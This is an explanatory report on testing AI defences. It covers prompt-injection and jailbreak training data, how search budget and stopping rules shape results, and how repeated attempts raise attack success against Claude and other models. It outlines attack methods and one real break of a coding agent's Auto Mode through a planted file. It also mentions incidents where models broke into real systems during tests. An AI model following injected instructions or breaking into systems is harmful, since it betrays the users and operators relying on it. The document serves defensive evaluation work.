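| RoboRacer | no certificate | 61.6% ± 10.5 | timeout | 1,729 ± 21 |

On the robot arm, enumeration certified 21 percentage points more of the safe states, which is a large gain compared with the variation between runs, even with only three runs. The differences on the unicycle and the cart-pole are well within that variation, and the gain on the pendulum is half a point. The abstract reports larger certified regions on every benchmark, but the cart-pole result doesn't support that.

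The time saving on the robot arm is less certain than the averages suggest. The three PGD runs had a mean of 7,955 seconds and a standard deviation of 10,340, which is possible only if one took about 20,000 seconds or more and the other two averaged about 2,000 or less. Those two runs therefore took about as long as a typical enumeration run. The longest run also lasted more than twice the 150-minute timeout that Clement and colleagues state, so it is unclear how long PGD was allowed to run on RoboRacer. The saving on the cart-pole is more consistent.

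Clement and colleagues attribute the cart-pole result to the shape of the boxes. The boxes have sides parallel to the axes, but the cart-pole's motion gives the failing region curved edges. Covering a thin, slanting strip of failures, for example, takes either a staircase of tiny boxes or one large box that is mostly free of failures, and most samples from the large box don't help train the certificate. The researchers suggest trying tilted boxes or many-sided shapes.

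These results don't isolate the effect of variety, because PGD searches for severe violations while samples from a box include mild ones, and the two searches can also find different numbers of counterexamples. A second experiment comes closer to separating number from variety. It replaced the boxes with random sampling from the whole state space and kept the number of candidates, the update rule and the verification schedule the same. On the pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 ± 506 training iterations and enumeration needed 1,563 ± 111. On the robot arm, random sampling produced no certificate within 5,000 iterations, while enumeration needed about 2,130.

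Random sampling finds varied counterexamples, because it draws evenly from the whole failing region, but it may find very few. If one state in 10,000 is a counterexample, 1,000 random candidates will usually contain none, while 1,000 candidates from boxes where half the states are counterexamples will contain about 500. The robot-arm result is therefore better evidence that training needs many counterexamples than that it needs varied ones.

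### Attacks clustered on two templates

For language models, Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a defence called ReTA. The University of Waterloo group, a different one from the group that built ASPIRE, used RL-Hammer to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and added the successful attacks to a training set of fixed templates. The new attacks clustered on two templates. After training on the combined set, the success rate of InjecAgent, a family of attacks not in the training data, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

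Damianakis and Psounis describe this as the effect of adding the clustered attacks. But the 25.7% was measured before any adversarial training, so the experiment compares training with no training, not clustered attacks with varied ones. Training lowered the average success rate across all five held-out attack families from 33.3% to 19.6%, and across the four other than InjecAgent from about 35% to 17%.

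The generated attacks clustered on two templates that are among those four families, so part of the improvement is probably resistance to familiar attacks. That fits the claim that training on a narrow range of attacks protects against only a narrow range. The increase for InjecAgent is weaker evidence, since it amounts to 21 of 420 test cases in one pilot experiment and could be due to chance.

The same study shows that factors other than the choice of attacks also limit a defence. He and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but also taught the model to reason before each action about whether that action served the user's request. The average attack success rate on the held-out families fell from 19.6% to 4.2%. For a genetic search that adapts its attacks to the defender, the rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%.

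They then tried to make the attacker more varied. A language model writes a short explanation of how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an encoder turns the explanations into embeddings. The method then looks for a "dictionary", a limited set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce the embeddings:

minimise ½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |Γ_kj|

The columns of X are the embeddings, the columns of D are the basic strategies, and Γ_kj is the weight of strategy k in explanation j. The second term keeps most weights at zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. A language model then grades how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. The method rescales this grade to an "explainability score" ES between 0 and 1 and gives the attacker an extra reward of 1 − ES. A reworded old attack therefore gets almost no extra reward. The method also rebuilds the dictionary regularly,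 so a new strategy loses its extra reward once the dictionary includes it.

He et al. ran the attacker with and without this reward and trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase. They tested the defenders on ChatInject, a held-out attack that imitates the markers separating messages in a chat. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% against the first phase's defender to 25% against the last phase's. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%.

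The downward trend is encouraging, but the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart. In the first phase, a fixed reference dictionary explained both sets of attacks about equally well, with scores of 0.80 and 0.78. Something other than variety, as this score measures it, must therefore have caused the 30-point difference, and it could also have caused the five-point difference at the end.

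### More attacks and weaker defenders

Five months later, the same four researchers published a larger comparison, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They collected attacks on 560 training tasks with three attackers: RL-Hammer, another reinforcement-learning attacker called PISmith, and their own PIPETTE-Red, which gives successful attacks a dictionary-based reward. They then trained defenders on each collection in two ways. Imitation learning teaches the model to act on an attacked task as it did on the clean version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

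They tested each defender on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using ChatInject and two adaptive searches. "Worst case" in the table is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Training tasks broken | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Worst case after reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
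| Worst case after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Training tasks broken | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| Worst case after reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Worst case after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but defenders trained on its attacks were weaker in three of the four settings. With 40 test tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so two of those three differences are only one or two tasks. Only the reinforcement learning result on Qwen3-4B shows a large difference, with 19 broken tasks against 11. A bigger collection therefore doesn't reliably make a better defender, but these results are weak evidence that it makes a worse one.

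The advantage of PIPETTE-Red is clearer. Its attacks produced the strongest defender in all four settings. In three of them, that defender also completed more ordinary tasks than the other two, so it didn't become safer merely by doing less. PIPETTE-Red also had the largest collection, but on Qwen3-4B it was only 16% larger than PISmith's and covered almost the same number of training tasks (395 against 385). PISmith's collection was 67% larger than RL-Hammer's and brought no consistent benefit, so size seems unlikely to explain a drop from 19 broken tasks to 8 after reinforcement and from 5 to 1 after imitation. Size is harder to rule out on Llama-8B, where PIPETTE-Red broke 50% more training tasks than PISmith.

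He and colleagues also checked whether the strategies in each collection could explain ChatInject, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a score of about 0.2, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.6. This supports variety as the cause, although nobody has checked the grading model against human labels. The attackers also differed in how they sampled, and He and colleagues say they have not established that low coverage is the only cause.

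### Defenders against other attackers

Another way to test training data is to train a defender on one method's attacks and attack it with another's. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, did this for chatbot jailbreaks. Their attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Here R(y) measures how toxic the chatbot's replies to prompt y are, and Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. Two equally successful prompts should then be equally likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can settle on one of them. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, and errors in estimating Z make training unstable. Stable-GFlowNet avoids the problem by comparing prompts in pairs, which makes Z cancel out. For each pair it minimises

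[ log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂)) ]²

Each method generated 1,024 prompts, and Kwon and colleagues counted the distinct successful ones by grouping similar embeddings. To train a defender, they fine-tuned the chatbot to answer a method's prompts with a standard refusal. In the table, each row is a defender and the last four columns give the success rates of the attacks on it. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning.

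| Defender trained on | Distinct attacks in that method's output | GFlowNet | Jailbreak-R1 | Rainbow Teaming | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 93.8% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 92.6% |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 4.7% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.1% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 83.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

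The comparison between the two GFlowNets is the most useful. Both broke the original chatbot with more than 92% of their prompts, but the stable version found over seven times as many distinct successful prompts. Its attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time against the defender trained on the older version's attacks, while the older version succeeded only 0.03% of the time against the defender trained on the stable version's. If the two training sets were the same size, they would differ mainly in variety, since the success rates were nearly equal, but Kwon and colleagues give the size only as n in their description of the test.

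However, the reverse test changes both the attacker and the defender, and Stable-GFlowNet produced the hardest attacks in the table. A fairer comparison uses attacks that neither defender trained on. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded with about 30 of 1,024 prompts against the defender trained on the older GFlowNet and about 6 against the one trained on Stable-GFlowNet. Rainbow Teaming succeeded with two or three against each. The varied training set still gives the better defense, but by a much smaller margin than 22.5% against 0.03%.

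A defender trained on more distinct attacks is also not necessarily stronger. Rainbow Teaming produced more distinct attacks than the older GFlowNet, but the defender trained on them did much worse against Stable-GFlowNet. The two GFlowNets have the same kind of objective and probably generate similar attacks, so training on attacks from one prepares a defender for the other. The similarity between training attacks and later attacks may matter more than the variety of the training attacks.

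### Variety with the number held fixed

Narrow training can also look adequate until someone searches for new attacks against the defence. According to Damianakis and Psounis, SecAlign was trained on only two simple types of attack and still resisted stronger ones it had not seen, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. In the ReTA study, fixed attacks from held-out families succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 3.5% of the time on average, and adaptive attacks 12.5%. Testing only with fixed attacks could therefore miss much of the benefit of varied training examples.

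The most direct evidence that variety itself helps comes from work on jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis report that Dabas and colleagues kept the training set the same size and found that robustness to unseen attacks improved as the set covered more attack skills. For prompt injection, the Qwen3-4B results in the PIPETTE study also suggest that variety helps, although the study did not match the collections exactly. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, and they leave a comparison with equal training budgets to future work. For control networks, the large gain on the robot arm came from a method that probably changed the number, variety and difficulty of the examples together.

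A developer with a large collection could test whether variety helps by drawing two training sets from it, one using a few attack techniques and the other many. The sets would have the same number of attacks and the same success rate against the original model. The developer would train several defenders on each set, then test them all against attacks from a search that wasn't used to build either set. Until someone runs this experiment for agents, it is reasonable to prefer the more varied of two otherwise similar collections, but not to give up many effective examples for a higher diversity score.

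## What does a longer search cost, and when should it stop?

A developer who wants a varied collection has to keep searching after the first success, and new kinds of failure get harder to find. Suppose a system has three failure modes. Each attempt hits the common one with probability 0.10, the uncommon one with probability 0.01 and the rare one with probability 0.001. The attempts are independent, and each hits at most one mode.

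An attempt succeeds with probability 0.111, so the first success takes about 9 attempts on average, and 90% of the time it comes from the common mode. The chance that n attempts all miss the rare mode is 0.999^n, so a tester needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. That is over 300 times as many as the first success takes on average.

If mode i has probability p_i, the expected number of modes found after n attempts is

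E[M(n)] = Σ_i [ 1 − (1 − p_i)^n ]

| Attempts | Expected modes found | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 111 |
| 2,995 | 2.95 | 332 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100, or from 100 to 1,000, adds slightly less than one mode. In the last row, the tester has about 332 adversarial examples, including 300 from the common mode and three from the rare one.

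Whether a longer search is expensive depends on the system being tested. VrdAttack makes about 20,000 queries to a small image classifier in under five seconds, but each of AUTOPI's 529 attempts per scenario runs an agent through a task. If one run costs ten cents, a first success costs about 90 cents, and a 95% chance of seeing the rare mode costs $300. Getting that chance in each of the 949 AgentDojo scenarios would cost about $284,000.

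### More inputs or more attempts on each

With 100,000 attempts, a tester can try 1,000 inputs 100 times each or 100 inputs 1,000 times each. If r is the true share of inputs that break and m the number of inputs tested, the standard error of the measured share is

SE = √( r(1 − r) / m )

At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the broad test's 1,000 inputs and 5 points for the deep test's 100. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 3 points either side in the broad test and 10 in the deep one. The broad test measures ASR@100, while the deep test measures ASR@1,000, which cannot be lower than ASR@100 for the same inputs and attacker.

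If every input has three failure modes like those above, the deep test finds an average of 2.63 per input and the broad test 1.73. But the broad test covers more inputs, so if no two inputs share a mode, it finds about 1,729 modes in total and the deep test 263. If all inputs share the same three modes, both tests hit the rare one about 100 times. So breadth is usually the better choice for collecting failures as well as for measuring a rate.

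Searching longer on one input makes sense when that input matters much more than the others, such as one where an agent can empty a bank account, or when a real attacker could make 1,000 attempts on the same target. It also saves money when new inputs are expensive because someone has to build and check each simulated inbox or website.

### Stopping at a success or at a fixed budget

First-success stopping can save most of the attempts in a test. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the limit is 100 attempts, the average number used per input is

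(1 − 0.9^100) / 0.1 ≈ 10

A test of 1,000 inputs then takes about 10,000 attempts instead of 100,000. But the reduction shrinks as the system gets more robust. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the search averages 63 attempts per input, and at 0.1% it averages 95. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. On such models, a search that stops at the first success will usually run to its limit.

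Stopping at the first success also makes it harder to estimate how often attempts succeed. A tester might divide one by the number of attempts each input took, then average these rates over inputs. If the true chance is 10%, this gives about 26%, because a success on the first or second attempt counts as a rate of 100% or 50%. Dividing all successes by all attempts corrects this if the inputs are equally vulnerable. But if attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the inputs and never on the rest, this method gives 0.9% when the true average is 5%, because the search spends most of its attempts on inputs where none succeed.

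With a fixed budget, the tester avoids both errors by making the same number of attempts on every input. The tester should choose that number in advance, because stopping when the figures look good can bias the result. But any one number will be too high for some inputs and too low for others. After 100 attempts, one input may have produced the same failure 40 times while another is still producing new ones. A tester who is collecting failure modes could instead stop when the estimated chance of finding a new one falls below a limit.

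### Estimating the chance of something new

The usual estimate of that chance comes from wartime code breaking. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper in which Good reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. If f₁ is the number of failure modes that have occurred exactly once in n attempts, the Good–Turing estimate is

Û = f₁ / n

This works because independent attempts could have come in any order. If they are shuffled, the last attempt reveals a new mode if no other attempt hit the same mode, which makes it one of the f₁ attempts whose mode occurs only once. The chance that the last attempt reveals a new mode is therefore f₁/n.

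The probabilities lead to the same result. A mode with probability p_i is still unseen after n attempts with probability (1 − p_i)^n, so the chance that the next attempt reveals a new mode is

U(n) = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^n

In n + 1 attempts, the same mode occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1) · p_i · (1 − p_i)^n, since the single hit can fall on any of the n + 1 attempts. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n + 1 gives

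E[f₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1) = U(n)

*Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, uses this identity and notes that f₁/n strictly estimates the chance one attempt earlier, U(n − 1). The difference is negligible in a long search.

Suppose 2,000 attempts have found 12 failure modes, four of them once and two twice. The estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new mode is 4/2,000, or 0.2%, so the next discovery should take about 500 attempts. At ten cents each, that is $50. A developer willing to pay $100 for a new mode would continue until the estimate fell below 0.1%. A related formula, which Chao published in 1984, estimates the number of modes still missing as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of modes seen exactly once and exactly twice. Here it gives 4²/(2 × 2) = 4, and since the formula is a lower bound, there are probably at least four more to find.

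Ecologists use these methods to estimate how many species a forest contains from the animals they have caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies them to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It treats each input as an animal, whose "species" might be the path the input takes through the program or the place where the program crashes. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

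The estimate is also useful when fuzzing has found no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that it then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would itself be a new species. Böhme gives the example of a client who wants this chance to be at most 10^(−8) per input. Even that may be too high when a fuzzer generates very many inputs. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for some 50 projects, an average of 200 billion each. At that rate, a chance of 10^(−8) would mean about 2,000 discoveries a day per project at first.

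The estimate is much less reliable in short searches with few modes. For the system with three modes, the true chance of a discovery after 100 attempts is about 0.46%. But in 57% of searches of that length, no mode occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though only about one search in ten has found the rare mode by then. A sensible stopping rule would therefore also require a minimum number of attempts.

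*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true chance by no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √( ln(4/γ) / n )

At 95% confidence, 1,000 attempts guarantee an error of at most 16 percentage points. Reducing that bound to 0.1 points takes about 26 million attempts, which is feasible for a fuzzer but not for most tests of agents. The error is usually smaller than the bound, which has to cover the worst case, but a tester can't rely on that to certify a limit of 0.1%.

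AI researchers have recently applied Good–Turing methods to other problems. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a language model could produce but hasn't yet, by extrapolating from those that appear rarely in its answers. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how often a deployed system will encounter situations for which it has too little data. It counts situations with only a few examples as well as those with none. The same refinement would be useful for attacks, since one lucky success is weak evidence about a failure mode.

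### Attackers that learn

The shuffling argument fails if earlier attempts influence later ones, as they do in most strong attacks on language models. An attacker that finds a working template and keeps rewording it will soon have found each of its modes more than once, so the estimate drops to zero. That may be accurate for this attacker, but we can't infer much from it about what another would find. For example, AUTOPI's rewrites of its seed produced no new techniques after attempt 100, but its sweep of the catalogue did.

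A sweep causes the opposite error. Suppose an attacker tries each of 132 catalogue entries once and 30 work. Each success has occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new discovery is 30/132, or 23%, although no entries are left to try.

AFL also learns, because it generates new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, and Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learning can change its behaviour much more than AFL does, so the result may not apply to it. A tester can instead stop the attacker's learning, draw a batch of independent attempts from it, and apply the estimate to that batch. The tester can also count whole searches instead of attempts, because searches from separate random starts are independent of each other even though the attempts within them are not. If a tester runs 20 such searches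 and three modes appear in only one search each, another search should find about 3/20 = 0.15 new modes.

None of this covers attacks that the tester's search would never produce. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in which its coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands without asking the user each time. An outside firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence.

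The security researcher Johann Rehberger then broke Auto Mode in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. His web page blocked the agent's normal way of reading it, so the agent downloaded an archive from the command line. The agent refused to run the program inside and wrote its own script instead, but it ran the script in a folder where Rehberger had put a file with the same name as a standard component, and the script loaded that file. The page never told the agent to do anything harmful, so more runs of scenarios built around planted instructions might never have exposed this weakness.

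### Judging, sorting and storing the results

A longer search also produces more results for someone to check. In a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to inject prompts into 13 models over three weeks. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so each apparent success needed two judgements. About one in 31 attempts succeeded, for a total of 8,648. The prize money was $40,000, or less than five dollars per success.

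Checking them by hand could easily cost more. Suppose an automatic judge catches every real success in a contest of that size but also flags 1% of the failed attempts. About 2,600 of the attempts it flagged, or 23%, would be false successes. A person spending five minutes on each flagged attempt would need about 940 hours to review them all. If the system were more robust and only 0.1% of attempts succeeded, the same judge would flag about ten false successes for every real one.

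Removing duplicates makes the review shorter. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks may just repeat the same one. Comparing embeddings for all 37 million pairs of 8,648 attacks takes fairly little compute, but a person or a language model still has to decide whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness. Reviewing a few examples from each group of similar attacks saves time but can miss a rare mode placed in a large group. In the three-mode example, the tester would be looking for three attacks among 332.

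Triage, or deciding which results to examine first, usually starts with a quick filter. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. The filter itself therefore needs testing, for example by reviewing a random sample of what it rejects.

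Testers also have to judge how severe each failure is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which attacks on a browser agent succeeded 29 times, and Anthropic staff checked by hand that all 29 were in low-severity scenarios. In one of the coding tests in the same document, about 4,550 attempts succeeded, too many to check individually at reasonable cost.

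Testers first developed the attacks in the browser test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and some still worked on the newer product with its safeguards switched off. An archive of working attacks is therefore useful for checking later versions, but it would also be useful to a thief. The developer has to control access to the archive and decide when to share an attack with other companies whose models it breaks. An AI agent that sorts the archive might also follow the prompt injections stored in it.

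### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish results for more than one attempt count. The Fable 5.1 card, from September 2026, uses a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 deduplicated attacks that were effective against many models. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
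| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's figures come from only five successes in 7,124 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to twice the measured rate. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test.

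The success rate for many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate with 100 attempts would be 99%. Some cases evidently take far more attempts than others, so the average chance per attempt overstates how quickly attacks will succeed on the remaining cases.

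For coding agents, the Fable 5.1 card reports the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios broken at least once. Gray Swan's automated attacker trained on 40 scenarios, then made 200 attempts on each. Anthropic ran the test with and without "probes", detectors that check the results of an agent's tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, no probes | Scenarios, probes |
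|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

For Opus 5, the probes stopped about four fifths of the successful attempts, but every scenario still broke at least once. A test that counted only broken scenarios would have shown no benefit from the probes. They would not stop an attacker who can make 200 attempts undetected, but they would make the agent much harder to break for an attacker who can make only a few attempts or who risks detection with each failure.

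The number of attempts means little unless the attacker's strength is also known. An earlier, weaker version of the same attacker, also given 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker reversed that order. The figures for Fable 5.1 also measure the product more than the model, because in the stronger attacker's test a safety classifier sent about 64% of its requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on responses from that model.

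Anthropic's tests also differ in how they divide their attempts. The coding test makes many attempts on each of 40 scenarios, which gives a standard error of 8 points at a true rate of 50%. At the same rate, the standard error is 5 points for the browser test, which used 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, and 13 points for a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts each. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 failed five times in one scenario and Fable 5.1 failed twice, in two different scenarios, so Opus 5 has the higher failure rate by attempt but the lower one by scenario. Anthropic treats the difference by attempt as noise.

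Developers do not yet routinely report how attack success grows with repeated attempts. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in spring 2026, only Anthropic's did this, although Google has since reported results for 150 attempts per scenario. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result for attacks planted in outside content as a single robustness score. If that score means 2.87% of single attempts succeed, the success rate over 100 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks always succeed on the same few cases and never on the others, to about 95%, if every case is equally vulnerable.
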